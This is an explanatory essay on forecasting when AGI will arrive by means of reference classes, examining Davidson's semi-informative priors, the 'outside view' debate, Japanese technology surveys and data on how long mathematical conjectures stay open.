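Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. A life insurer does roughly this when it narrows from all men to fifty-year-old men who smoke, and stops before the numbers become too small. One objection is that each narrowing trades sample size for relevance, and the advice gives no exact point at which to stop. The advice also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other, as with Venn's patient. For AGI, the narrowest class is past attempts to build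 AGI. That class contains no successes, so using it alone leads back to Laplace's rule and its faults.

Another remedy is to choose cases that share the causes of the outcome. A doctor who understood how Madeira's climate affects the lungs would use the record for tuberculosis and ignore nationality. *The propensity theory* (2007) proposes such a solution, based on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's approach to causation. The objection is that this requires already knowing the causes. For AGI, this would mean knowing whether the main obstacle is computing power, the number of researchers or a missing insight. A semi-informative prior leaves out most evidence on that question, and a forecaster who knew the answer would need past cases less.

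Davidson uses several classes at once. He included some that suggest high probabilities and some that suggest low ones, so that the forecast would not depend on a single choice. In a note to his summary, he explains that he gives a class more weight if AGI is a typical member of it, if the argument from the class to a number is convincing, and if its members are likely to be about equally hard.

Averaging across classes still requires the forecaster to choose which classes to include and how to weight them. Davidson selected his four classes because he could derive a somewhat meaningful limit or estimate from each, not because they were the most relevant ones available. Reviewers proposed others, including hard business problems, ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, and the delay between the first idea for a technology and its realisation, as with computers from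 Babbage to Turing. If a forecaster listed immortality, teleportation and soothsaying as separate classes, long-unmet ambitions would count three times, and the average would fall without any new evidence.

Even when forecasters agree on the classes and weight them equally, the yearly probability depends on how they average. In the invented example, the two probabilities are 1/61 and 1/951, and their average is about 1/115. Averaging the two values of N instead gives 506, or a probability of 1/506, and the geometric mean gives about 1/241. The highest of these results is more than four times the lowest, and there is no basis in the reference classes for choosing one method over another.

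Davidson avoided this calculation by combining his classes informally, since he did not find a precise formula useful. As a result, readers cannot reproduce the step from the four classes to his central value of 1/300. He thinks people could reasonably differ from his numbers by at least a factor of three in either direction. He argues that several weak arguments can together narrow the range even when none is convincing alone. That is true if their errors are largely independent, but one person chose and interpreted all four classes, so the errors may well be in the same direction.

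### Construction projects and AGI

The best-known practical use of reference classes is in construction, where conditions are much more favourable. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Reference Class Forecasting*, the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg developed his method in the early 2000s from research on very large projects. The UK Treasury adopted it as policy in 2003, and a 2004 report by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI set out standard corrections, called uplifts, for planners to add to their estimates.

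A planner using the method collects finished projects of the same type and looks at how far their final costs exceeded their budgets. Suppose half of past railways cost at least 40% more than planned. A planner willing to accept an even chance of a further overrun would add 40% to the budget for the next railway. One who wanted a lower chance would use the same distribution to choose a larger percentage.

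This works because many railways exist, they resemble one another, and planners tend to make similar mistakes on each. A new railway also differs from past ones no more than they differ from each other. Planners have a detailed estimate to correct and little doubt that engineers can build the railway, and they can use the next few projects to check whether the uplift was about right. AGI has no finished cases and no agreed estimate to correct. The nearest comparisons are goals from other fields, which have little in common with AGI or with each other, and nobody can check the first-trial probability against a series of later AGI projects.

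*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem for a system that makes many individual predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. On this argument, they cannot solve it for a forecast of AGI's arrival, which is a single case.

The encyclopedia entry nevertheless applies Flyvbjerg's reasoning to AI. Its reference class is earlier periods of optimism that ended in "AI winters", when funding and interest collapsed. It treats the claim that this time is different as a sign of the bias that the method corrects. This gives a much more pessimistic outlook than a reference class of successful research fields would.

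### The dispute over the term "outside view"

The term "outside view" gained a good reputation because the method worked in ordinary planning, and several writers have objected to applying it to looser comparisons. In a 1993 paper that EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites for the distinction, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat important decisions as unique even when they could consult the record of similar ones. They thought people would need a deliberate effort to ignore a problem's special features, because doing so can feel irresponsible.

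People were already disputing in 2005 whether the advice extends to events without obvious precedents. In a mailing-list exchange, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, one participant suggested taking past predictions of events supposedly unlike anything before as the reference class, and counting how many of those events happened and how long they took. Another objected that if a reference class isn't immediately obvious, nobody can make one up and call the result an outside view. A further message answered that statistical analysis is possible on any set of items, though some models will work better than others. This is correct, but it doesn't help a forecaster identify the better models when there are no outcomes to test them on.

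Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed the objection further in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He described an experiment in which one group made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. A second group, asked only for a date, expected to finish four days before. Both finished about three days before. Yudkowsky argued that looking at past performance works well here because each new case resembles the old cases as closely as they resemble one another, and similar forces produce the result every time.

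Yudkowsky contrasted this with attempts to forecast AI that improves itself. One writer on LessWrong had compared belief in such AI with past beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly always been wrong. The economist Robin Hanson, who later reviewed Davidson's report, had compared the arrival of such AI with that of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Each brought faster growth, and Hanson projected that after the next such change the economy would double every week or two. Yudkowsky could offer a third class, the origin of life and the shift from evolution to human design, which suggested an even sharper break. He called this exchange of rival classes "reference class tennis". People have no agreed way to tell which comparison is apt until after the event.

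Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with many other arguments and had never tried to end the discussion with one projection. He also saw outside and inside views as ends of a continuum. Outside views use fairly superficial features that have proved useful in many settings, while inside views use more specialised concepts and longer chains of inference. On this account, a loose comparison can still be worth making, and should be judged by how well tested its concepts are.

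By 2021 people were using "outside view" to mean much more than reasoning from past cases. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed the ways they used it, including extending trends, deferring to experts, averaging several models and distrusting claims that sound strange. His lists of outside views and inside views both included Cotra's forecast from biological anchors. Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved reference classes, and worried that people were giving the other methods credibility based on experiments that had not tested them. He proposed that people drop both terms and name the method they are using.

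Kokotajlo did not object to reference classes, and he cited Davidson's four as a case where the term referred to real classes. But he reserved "reference class forecasting" for large samples of closely similar cases and suggested "analogy" for anything weaker. By that standard, most of Davidson's classes are analogies. The conjectures form a proper sample but have little in common with AGI. The ambitious research goals are more relevant, but they come from a short, selective list.

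Some later reviewers of *Taboo "Outside View"* defended the old terms. One argued that people misuse many valuable words, and that the remedy is to ask what a speaker means. Another still found it helpful to distinguish reasoning based on patterns (the outside view) from reasoning about mechanisms, but did not assume that either was better. Kokotajlo called the milder advice sensible but stood by his proposal.

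## Ambitious goals of science and engineering fields

Davidson gives the most weight to the reference class of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious field of science or engineering is explicitly trying to build. He counts a technology as feasible if a large proportion of experts say that it will eventually be possible and a reasonable proportion say that it may be possible within a few decades. AGI met both conditions in the expert surveys he cites from 2017 and 2020. About forty organisations were working on it, including the London laboratory DeepMind, which spent $483 million on its roughly 700 employees in 2018.

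Davidson discusses this class in a supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*. He writes that he would ideally have collected data on how often fields with ambitious goals succeed. Instead he lists major achievements of the past three centuries as an "intuition pump", a set of examples that makes a conclusion feel reasonable. He concludes that nobody should give a very low probability to AI research reaching one of its central aims after a hundred years of sustained effort.

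### The list of achievements

The table sets out the list, with the length of each period.

| Achievement | Start | End | Years | What had happened by the end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle physics | 1895 | 1970 | 75 | Physicists had the standard model |
| Nuclear technology | 1930 | 1945 | 15 | The atom bomb existed |
| Periodic table | 1789 | 1871 | 82 | Mendeleev had published his table |
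| Role of DNA | 1927 | 1957 | 30 | Biologists understood how DNA, RNA and proteins are related |
| Reading and editing DNA | 1927 | 2020 | 93 | Biologists could sequence, synthesise and edit DNA |
| Antibiotics | 1900 | 1962 | 62 | Most of today's classes were on the market |
| Flight | 1900 | 1969 | 69 | People had landed on the moon and flown a jumbo jet |
| Digital computing | 1945 | 2015 | 70 | More than 3 billion people used the internet |
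| Solar power | 1881 | 2017 | 136 | Solar panels supplied 2.6% of the world's electricity |
| Electrification | 1880 | 1960 | 80 | The United States and Britain had electrified |
| Steam power | 1712 | 1860 | 148 | Steam engines supplied 80% of power in the United States |

The report gives a median of 75 years for eleven examples, while the supplement gives a mean of 78 years for what appear to be ten. The counts match if the DNA entry, which has two milestones, is treated as two achievements. The nuclear entry has two end dates, the bomb in 1945 and the first nuclear power plant in 1951, and the mean is 78 only with the earlier date.

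Most of the periods begin with something people did not know or could not do. In 1895 physicists did not know that electrons exist or that energy comes in discrete amounts, but by 1970 they had a single theory covering every fundamental force except gravity. In 1789 leading chemists doubted Antoine Lavoisier's definition of an element, but Mendeleev's 1871 table correctly implied that some elements were still undiscovered. In 1900 doctors treated infections mostly with folk remedies.

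Davidson uses the list to show that a few decades of research can bring very large advances, and have done so in fields as different as physics, medicine, transport and energy. He does not present the list as complete.

### Three first-trial probabilities

Davidson draws three numbers from this class: an optimistic estimate of 1/50, a conservative estimate of 1/300 and a lower bound of 1/3000. The table shows what these and two intermediate values imply with one virtual success. The last column assumes a 1956 start and 64 failures.

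| First-trial probability | AGI in first 30 years | AGI in first 50 years | AGI in first 100 years | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | 38% | 51% | 67% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 23% | 33% | 50% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 9% | 14% | 25% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 1.5% |
| 1/3000 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 3.2% | 0.5% |

The optimistic estimate uses the list with little adjustment. If AGI takes about as long as the average achievement, the first-trial probability should be between 1/100 and 1/50. Matching the median of 75 years exactly gives 1/76. Someone who thinks AGI resembles the faster achievements could choose 1/50, which implies about an even chance of success within fifty years.

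For the conservative estimate, Davidson gives four reasons to go lower:

- AGI may be an especially ambitious goal, even compared with the achievements on the list.
- AGI may take the form of thousands of specialised systems. Extending them to every human task could take more than a century and need several separate breakthroughs.
- Fields may succeed less often with goals they set in advance than through open-ended exploration. AI research could then produce something transformative that isn't AGI, although the broad definition of AGI weakens this point.
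- Davidson chose examples that had worked out, so the list contains no failures.

He quantifies only the last of these reasons, dividing the estimate by three. Dividing 1/100 by three gives 1/300, with no further reduction for the other three reasons. If he started from 1/50, the same division would give 1/150, and a further factor of two would cover the other three reasons together. He seems to have settled on 1/300 partly because it implies a 25% chance of AGI within a hundred years, which he says "feels roughly right" as a conservative view.

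Davidson bases the lower bound on how low a probability someone could give without being overconfident, not on the durations. He judges that AGI should have more than a 3% chance within a hundred years of sustained effort, or more than a 1% chance within thirty. Either judgement gives a bound of about 1/3000. In support, he argues that a lot can happen in a century, that nobody had tried systematically before 1956, and that the human brain is a physical system with general intelligence. He concedes that the brain does not settle whether a non-biological system can be generally intelligent.

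Davidson thinks the bound should probably be higher, at 1/1000. In Open Philanthropy's shorter summary, he favours at least a 5% chance within the first fifty years, which corresponds to about 1/950. That gives at least a 1% chance of AGI by 2036 and 7% by 2100.

Forecasts for 2036 based on this one list therefore range from 0.5% to 12%. The spread comes mostly from judgements about how much harder AGI is than the listed achievements and how many failures the list omits, with little contribution from the durations.

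### Start dates and end dates

Four of the end dates mark the wide adoption of a technology that already worked, and the listed periods for these four begin with the first success. Steam engines were on sale in 1712, the first solar panel dates from 1881, and the first general-purpose digital computer dates from 1945. Davidson defines AGI as arriving once programs can do the work at no greater cost than a person, even if hardly anyone uses them yet. The comparable period for steam power would end in 1712, but the list doesn't give its start date.

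Adoption dates also depend on an arbitrary threshold. Solar power took 136 years to supply 2.6% of the world's electricity. It would have met a 1% threshold sooner, and it had still not reached 10% in 2017.

Removing computing, solar power, electrification and steam leaves seven achievements with a median of 69 years and a mean of 61. This raises the first-trial probability that matches the median from 1/76 to 1/70, and the chance of AGI by 2036 only slightly, from 10.3% to 10.7%.

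Even in the remaining cases, the length of the period depends heavily on which dates are chosen. The period for flight runs from 1900, when nobody had achieved controlled heavier-than-air flight, to the moon landing and the jumbo jet. If it ended instead with the Wright brothers' flight in 1903, it would last three years. If it also started in 1799, when the English engineer George Cayley sketched a fixed-wing aeroplane, it would last 104 years. The median for the seven achievements is 62 years if flight took three years and 75 if it took 104.

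Several of the achievements were not goals at the start date. No physicist in 1895 was trying to complete the standard model, and no biologist in 1927 was trying to edit genes. Nobody could have planned an atom bomb in 1930, because nuclear fission was not discovered until the end of 1938. Three of the entries (particle physics, the periodic table and the role of DNA) are discoveries rather than technologies. With the dates given, none of the eleven is a technology that a field was already trying to build at the start date and first got to work at the end date. The list supports the general claim that research can achieve a great deal in a few decades, but it is not a sample of the class that Davidson defined.

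Counting from when someone adopted the goal would make some periods much shorter. The bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of fission, and the United States reached the moon eight years after President Kennedy proposed it in 1961. In both cases a government committed to the goal once the basic science was in place. AI researchers adopted their goal at the founding of the field, when they knew little about what it would require. Davidson's early start dates may therefore give a fairer comparison with AI than the dates of formal commitment, even though the resulting periods include years when nobody was pursuing the goal.

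### How many failures are missing

The absence of failures affects the estimate much more than the choice of dates does. Nine of the eleven achievements took less than a hundred years. Suppose for each of the eleven there were two other goals, equally ambitious and seemingly feasible, that researchers pursued for a century without success. Nine of the class's 33 members would then have succeeded within a hundred years, a success rate of 27%. With one virtual success, this rate converts to a first-trial probability of about 1/270.

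The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of missing failures.

| Missing failures per success | Share reached within 100 years | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 1/23 | 16% |
| 1 | 41% | 1/145 | 7.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 1/270 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 14% | 1/630 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 7% | 1/1250 | 1.2% |
| 24 | 3% | 1/3000 | 0.5% |

The conservative estimate of 1/300 corresponds to slightly more than two missing failures per success, and the lower bound of 1/3000 to about 24. Davidson does not estimate the number, and the list gives no help with it. (The top row is higher than his optimistic estimate because it matches the success rate at a hundred years instead of the median. It would also imply that half of such goals succeed within 22 years, when only one of the eleven did.)

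Davidson has two replies, which he says address the problem "to a small extent". The first is that researchers would probably give up if the goal were hopeless. The trials would then stop, because a trial in his framework is a calendar year in which a serious field keeps working towards AGI. The work has continued for decades, which suggests that AGI, or something close to it, is a promising aim. The second reply is that experts think AGI is feasible, which makes it more like the listed successes than like a random research goal.

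The reply about sustained effort has some force, because a goal that researchers soon abandon adds only a few failed years to the record. The eleven achievements took 860 years in total, an average of one success every 78 years. Adding 22 failures that each lasted a century raises the total to 3,060 years, or one success every 278 years. If researchers had dropped each of those 22 goals after twenty years, the total would be 1,300 years, or one success every 118 years. The 118-year average is somewhat too favourable, because it rests on the assumption that the abandoned goals would have had the usual chance of success if work had continued, and researchers tend to abandon a goal when its prospects look poor.

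Including famous unfinished projects has little effect on the average under this method. By the end of 2020, physicists had been trying to get power from nuclear fusion for about seventy years, and the first proposals for a quantum computer were about forty years old. Counting both as failures moves the average from 1/78 to 1/88. Lowering it to 1/300 would take about 2,400 more years of failed effort, equivalent to 35 projects as long as fusion. A forecaster who thinks 1/300 is too high must therefore believe that people have forgotten many long, serious efforts, or that AGI is much harder than the goals on the list.

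The two replies also overlap, since researchers keep working on a goal largely because they believe it is feasible. The strength of each reply depends on how often fields reach the goals that their experts consider feasible. Several records of past predictions include failures, so they provide some evidence of this success rate.

### Japan's surveys of expected technologies

The largest of these records comes from Japan, which has surveyed experts on the future of science and technology about every five years since 1971. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, describes how the surveys work. In each one, experts estimate when several hundred "topics", such as the development of an HIV vaccine, will be realised within the next thirty years or so. The surveys use the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire at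 least twice and see a summary of everyone's answers before answering again. Later, expert panels judge each topic to be fully realised, partly realised or not realised.

The organisers chose the topics before anyone knew the results, so the record avoids the bias in Davidson's list. The table takes the size of each survey from Yokoo, and the results after about twenty years from the *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) by the Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所).

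| Survey | Topics | Year of assessment | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The result depends heavily on whether the middle category, partial realisation, counts as success. If only full realisation counts, success rates of 10% to 28% over twenty years convert to first-trial probabilities between about 1/180 and 1/50. Counting partial realisation as well raises the range to roughly 1/12 to 1/5.

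Full realisation is the better comparison for AGI, which requires programs that can do virtually any cognitive task. Partial realisation can mean very little. For example, in 1992 experts forecast that researchers would develop AI technology imitating the brain's thought processes by 2017. According to Yokoo, assessors had classed this topic as partly realised by the end of 2009.

The Institute for Future Engineering found that later surveys had more topics about explaining a phenomenon or bringing a technology into wide use. Wide use depends on social conditions and is hard to assess, so the panels often chose "partly realised". The decline in full realisation from 28% to 10% therefore does not show that research became less successful.

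The figures for the 1971 survey may also be too high. According to NISTEP, the Japanese science policy institute that now runs the surveys, the first assessment covered only 530 of the 644 topics. It included topics with forecast dates before 1991, but those with later dates only if they had already come true. This reintroduces some of the selection bias that the surveys otherwise avoid. If none of the omitted topics had come true, the share that was at least partly realised would fall from 64% to about 53%.

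The share of fully realised topics rises over time, but the share not realised at all stays at around 30%. Yokoo concludes that these topics were either out of reach for decades or had become obsolete. The institute's later *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), which covered 1,596 topics from 1990s surveys, again found that about 70% were at least partly realised.

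This pattern does not fit Davidson's formula well. If 30% of goals are still open after twenty years, the formula predicts that about 18% will be open after forty. A remainder that stays open suggests that some goals have almost no chance of being achieved for a very long time, and that a forecaster should allow for them separately. Davidson does so by reserving part of his initial probability, 10% in the central case, for AGI being impossible. The remainder in the Japanese surveys is larger, although it includes some goals that stopped mattering. In the surveys of 1987 and 1992, an alternative technology had overtaken about 30% of the unrealised topics, including a worldwide network of digital telephone lines forecast for 2004.

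Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure overall, and the cause of more than 75% of failures in medicine. One long-standing medical goal was to stop cancer from spreading through the body. In 1977, experts expected a practical method by 1993. In 1992, they expected one by 2007 or 2011, depending on the part of the survey. In the survey published in 2010, they expected researchers to establish a method by 2023 and doctors to use it widely by 2032. Over those 33 years, the expected wait for a method fell only from 16 years to 13. The goal had both the sustained effort and the expert confidence that Davidson relies on, so neither criterion would have excluded it.

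The experts were sometimes too pessimistic as well. The 1992 survey contained 46 life science topics that they did not expect before 2010, and the assessors judged 29 of these at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and in space, only one or two topics came true early. In a survey just before the announcement of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, experts predicted that livestock would be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo attributes such misses to the method of reporting the median answer, which hides the minority who expect a breakthrough.

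### Two American records

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to score each forecast independently. Muehlhauser (2016) describes the procedure in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Scores ranged from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made the expert wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Scores of 3 and 4 meant that the innovation had not happened yet or that the forecast was wrong. A forecast counted as accurate if its average score was 2 or lower, and about 45% passed.

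A success rate of 45% over 33 years converts to a first-trial probability of about 1/41. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, which gives roughly 1/9, but success rates were much lower in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

The high rate for computing gives only limited support to AGI, even though AGI is also a goal of computer science. The computing forecasts were mostly about making existing machines cheaper and more widespread, so they are better evidence about the growth of computing power than about whether researchers could reproduce human intelligence.

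Muehlhauser warns that the results are hard to interpret. The eight judges disagreed widely about how many forecasts had come true, partly because the wording was often vague, and no poll from 1967 shows how bold the forecasts seemed then. He is more confident that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between five to one against and five to one in favour. The top of that range is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the original 100 were more likely than that.

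*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what later happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject was not related at all.

These findings weaken Davidson's reply about feasibility. If experts predict technology little better than other people, relying on their belief that a goal is feasible excludes fewer hopeless cases than he suggests. The evidence is indirect, because his definition of feasibility requires only that a technology may be possible within decades, while Wise studied predictions about what would actually happen. A field might be good at recognising what is possible but still predict poorly when it will happen.

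### What the records imply for AGI

The table puts the success rates on the same scale as Davidson's three values, using one virtual success.

| Record | Success rate | Period | First-trial probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese surveys, fully realised | 10% to 28% | 20 years | 1/180 to 1/50 |
| Japanese surveys, at least partly realised | 64% to 84% | 20 years | 1/12 to 1/5 |
| Kahn and Wiener, all fields | 45% | 33 years | 1/41 |
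| Kahn and Wiener, computing and communications | about 80% | 33 years | 1/9 |

These probabilities are all likely too high for AGI. Kahn and Wiener chose innovations they thought very likely. Experts expected most of the Japanese topics to be realized in the medium term, and the Institute for Future Engineering classed only 2.5% of them as long-range. Work on many of the topics had also begun before the survey, so the rates do not describe a field's first years. And most of the goals were far narrower than AGI. For example, experts in 1971 correctly expected a solar cell material that converts more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, which is a single product with a single measure of success.

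Davidson's optimistic value of 1/50 is at the top of the range for fully realised topics in Japan. To accept it, a forecaster would have to think that AGI in 1956 was about as hard as an ordinary item on one of these lists. The conservative value of 1/300 is 1.7 to 6 times lower than the values in that range, which seems a reasonable allowance for a much more ambitious goal. The records contain too few goals on the scale of AGI to show whether that allowance should be several times larger.

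## Mathematical conjectures

Davidson's list of research achievements contains no failures, and its dates are open to dispute. The date for solar power, for example, depends on how widely the technology must spread before it counts. Records of mathematical conjectures are better on both counts. A conjecture is a precise statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. The date when someone posed it is roughly known, a proof or a counterexample settles it, and reference works list conjectures that are still open. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his "last theorem" in about 1637, for instance, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994.

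Davidson included mathematical conjectures because AGI might require a deep insight, such as an algorithmic breakthrough. If one missing idea is the main obstacle, the time needed to develop AGI could resemble the time needed to prove a conjecture.

### The AI Impacts data

The data come from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Bergal (2020), in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, describes how the group collected conjectures referenced on Wikipedia in 2014 and recorded when each was proposed and, if resolved, when. The group updated the list in 2020. The write-up links to the list but does not give the number of conjectures or a margin of error for the result.

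Some of the conjectures were still open, so the total time they would take to resolve was unknown. AI Impacts handled them with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics for studies that end while some patients are still alive. The method counts an open conjecture as unsolved up to its current age and excludes it from the calculation after that.

Take five invented conjectures. Mathematicians solved three of them, after 20, 60 and 120 years, and the other two are still open at ages 30 and 80. Ignoring the open ones would give a median wait of 60 years. The estimator goes through the solutions in order:

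- At 20 years, all five conjectures are under observation and mathematicians solve one, so the share unsolved falls to 4/5.
- At 60 years, three are under observation, because the 30-year-old conjecture has no record beyond that age. Mathematicians solve one of the three, so the share falls by a third, to 8/15 or 53%.
- At 120 years, only one is left under observation, and its solution takes the share to zero.

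The median wait is therefore 120 years, twice the figure from the solved cases alone.

An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years closely fits the unsolved share of the real conjectures, meaning that half are still open after 117 years. The yearly chance of a solution is the natural logarithm of 2 divided by 117, or about 1/169, which Davidson rounds to 1/170. The fit omits the point at 750 years, where the unsolved share reaches zero, because the spreadsheet function could not accept a zero. Bergal judged that the point would have fitted reasonably well anyway.

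### Three forecasts from one dataset

Davidson used 1/170 as the first-trial probability. With one virtual success and 64 failures, the updating formula gives a chance of AGI by 2036 of:

16/(169 + 64 + 16) = 6.4%

The same calculation to 2100 gives 25.6%. Davidson reports the two figures as 6% and 25%.

But 1/170 is the fitted rate for conjectures of every age, and the formula treats it as the rate for a new one. After 64 years of failure, the formula gives a yearly chance of 1/234, while the AI Impacts curve still gives 1/170. Davidson's figure therefore includes a reduction for past failure that does not appear in the conjecture data.

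One way to correct this is to match the half-life. A constant chance of 1/170 a year corresponds to a half-life of about 118 years. With one virtual success, the formula reaches 50% after N − 1 trials, so N should be 119. The chance by 2036 then becomes 16/(118 + 64 + 16), or 8.1%.

A forecaster could also follow the exponential curve exactly and assume that the annual chance of success stays at 1/170, no matter how long the goal has gone unmet. The chance of success within sixteen years is then 1 − (169/170)^16, or 9.0%.

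| Use of the data | Solved within 50 years | Within 100 years | Within 200 years | Within 400 years | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability of 1/170 | 23% | 37% | 54% | 70% | 6.4% | 26% |
| Half-life of 118 years | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% | 8.1% | 31% |
| Constant rate of 1/170 | 26% | 45% | 69% | 91% | 9.0% | 38% |

The last row is close to the AI Impacts curve. With a matched half-life, the formula stays near that curve for the first century, then underestimates the share of conjectures solved. Davidson's version underestimates the share throughout. AI research was 64 years old at the end of 2020, so the early part of the curve matters most for the 2036 estimate, and 8.1% seems a better reading of the data than 6.4%.

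The case for also keeping the rate constant depends on why it was constant for conjectures. If conjectures vary in difficulty, the average rate should fall with age, because mathematicians solve the easy ones first. Suppose half of them have a 1/50 chance of being solved each year and half have a 1/500 chance. The average starts at about 1/91. After a century, 86% of the conjectures still open are hard ones, and the average has dropped to about 1/220.

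The AI Impacts curve has no such decline. Notable conjectures are very unlikely to be about equally difficult, so something probably offset the effect. The most likely explanation is that mathematics grew. A conjecture that turned 100 in the twentieth century had far more people working on it, with better tools, than when it was new. If so, the constant rate of 1/170 already includes a rise in effort, and a forecaster who uses it for AI should not add an allowance for growth in the field.

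The number of virtual successes also matters here. With a first-trial probability of 1/170, the chance by 2036 is 5.0% with half a virtual success and 8.7% with ten. The whole range, from 5% to 9%, is much narrower than the 0.5% to 12% from Davidson's judgements about ambitious research goals. Most of this precision comes from having a fitted curve, and it applies to conjectures rather than to AGI.

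### How a conjecture becomes notable

Mathematicians pose and settle many conjectures that never become widely known. A conjecture usually has to remain unsolved for some time before it gets a name and an encyclopedia article, so a list of notable conjectures leaves out most of those that were settled quickly. AGI was the declared aim of a field from the start, so it did not have to remain unsolved to become notable.

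This delay has a modest effect on its own. Suppose that every conjecture on the list had to stay open for twenty years before anyone considered it notable. Any conjecture solved within those twenty years would have been left off the list. Subtracting them from the average wait of about 170 years would give a rate of about 1/150 per year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would rise from 6.4% to 7.0%.

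Bergal lists other biases. Especially hard conjectures may be more notable, which would make the estimated rate too low for conjectures in general. But people may also be more likely to remember old conjectures that were solved, and to remember solutions from the last few years, both of which would make the rate too high. The last hundred years of the curve is also based on few cases. Without a list of forgotten conjectures, nobody can tell which bias is largest.

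Davidson describes the sample as "not explicitly selected for difficulty". That is an advantage over a list of famous unsolved problems, but it means the conjectures range from minor puzzles to problems that occupied mathematicians for centuries. The rate of 1/170 applies to a conjecture drawn at random from the sample, so someone who thinks AGI resembles the hardest ones should use a lower rate. If AGI had an even chance of taking at least as long as Fermat's last theorem, about 357 years, the formula would give a 3.7% probability of AGI by 2036.

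The data also measure how long a conjecture stayed open, not how long anyone worked on it. In an interview with Epoch AI, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that a good number of open problems have perhaps had only a few hours of anyone's attention. Conjectures with Wikipedia articles have had much more than that, but probably not a serious effort every year. Davidson counts a year as a trial only if AI research continues through it. If mathematicians worked seriously on a typical conjecture in half the years it was open, the rate per year of work would be 1/85, and the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 9.8%.

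These problems are smaller than those in Davidson's other classes, and he calls the conjecture data the best of any class. He still considers conjectures the least informative class, because he doubts that resolving a conjecture is much like developing AGI.

That doubt is well founded, because a conjecture is a single fixed statement that one argument can settle. AGI is a much broader goal, and even after an insight, people would still have to build, train and run the systems. Mathematicians can also settle a conjecture by disproving it, and no comparable result would count as building AGI. Bergal claims only that the data may help predict how long it will take to solve open theoretical problems in AI, to the extent that those resemble problems in mathematics. Building AGI may require solving several such problems, or none.

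### A test on open conjectures

Another advantage of conjectures is that forecasters can test a method on many of them at once. In *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace's rule of succession performs*, Sempere (2023) compiled 206 open conjectures with the year each was posed, then used Laplace's rule to predict how many would be solved after three, five and ten years.

For a conjecture that has been open for twenty years, Laplace's rule gives a 1/22 chance of being resolved in the following year, almost eight times the AI Impacts rate. The totals differ less because many of the conjectures are older.

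| Period | Solutions under Laplace's rule (90% interval) | Expected solutions at 1/170 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 6 to 16 | 3.6 |
| Five years | 11 to 24 | 6.0 |
| Ten years | 23 to 40 | 11.8 |

The two methods disagree by a factor of about three, so the results could show that at least one of them is wrong. Sempere also suggested running the same experiment with semi-informative priors. This would be one of the few ways to check the method against outcomes, but it would not show whether conjectures are a good guide to AGI. Solutions by AI have since complicated the longer comparisons.

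### AI begins to solve open problems

Until 2025, people did nearly all the work behind the solutions in records like these, sometimes using computers to check cases. AI's early contributions were modest. Many concerned the hundreds of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, which vary widely in difficulty. Scientific American reported that most of the help was a kind of improved literature search, although in at least two cases a language model produced an original proof with little human input.

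In *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, April 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that AI models were good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit". He also warned of "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Nobody knew how many attempts had failed, so a list of AI's successes at that point had the same defect as Davidson's list of research achievements.

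The Manifold prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* covers the conjectures that Wikipedia listed as open in August 2025. In December 2025, traders gave a 13% chance that AI would solve at least one before 2027. By April 2026, that figure had risen to 29%. At the historical rate of 1/170 per conjecture per year, mathematicians would have about a 53% chance of solving at least one of the 129 in a given year, so the traders considered AI much less likely to solve one than mathematicians had been.

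After that, progress was very fast. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a problem in geometry. In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), a set of results that each resolved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Noga Alon, a mathematician who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that such models were "changing dramatically the way mathematical research is being done".

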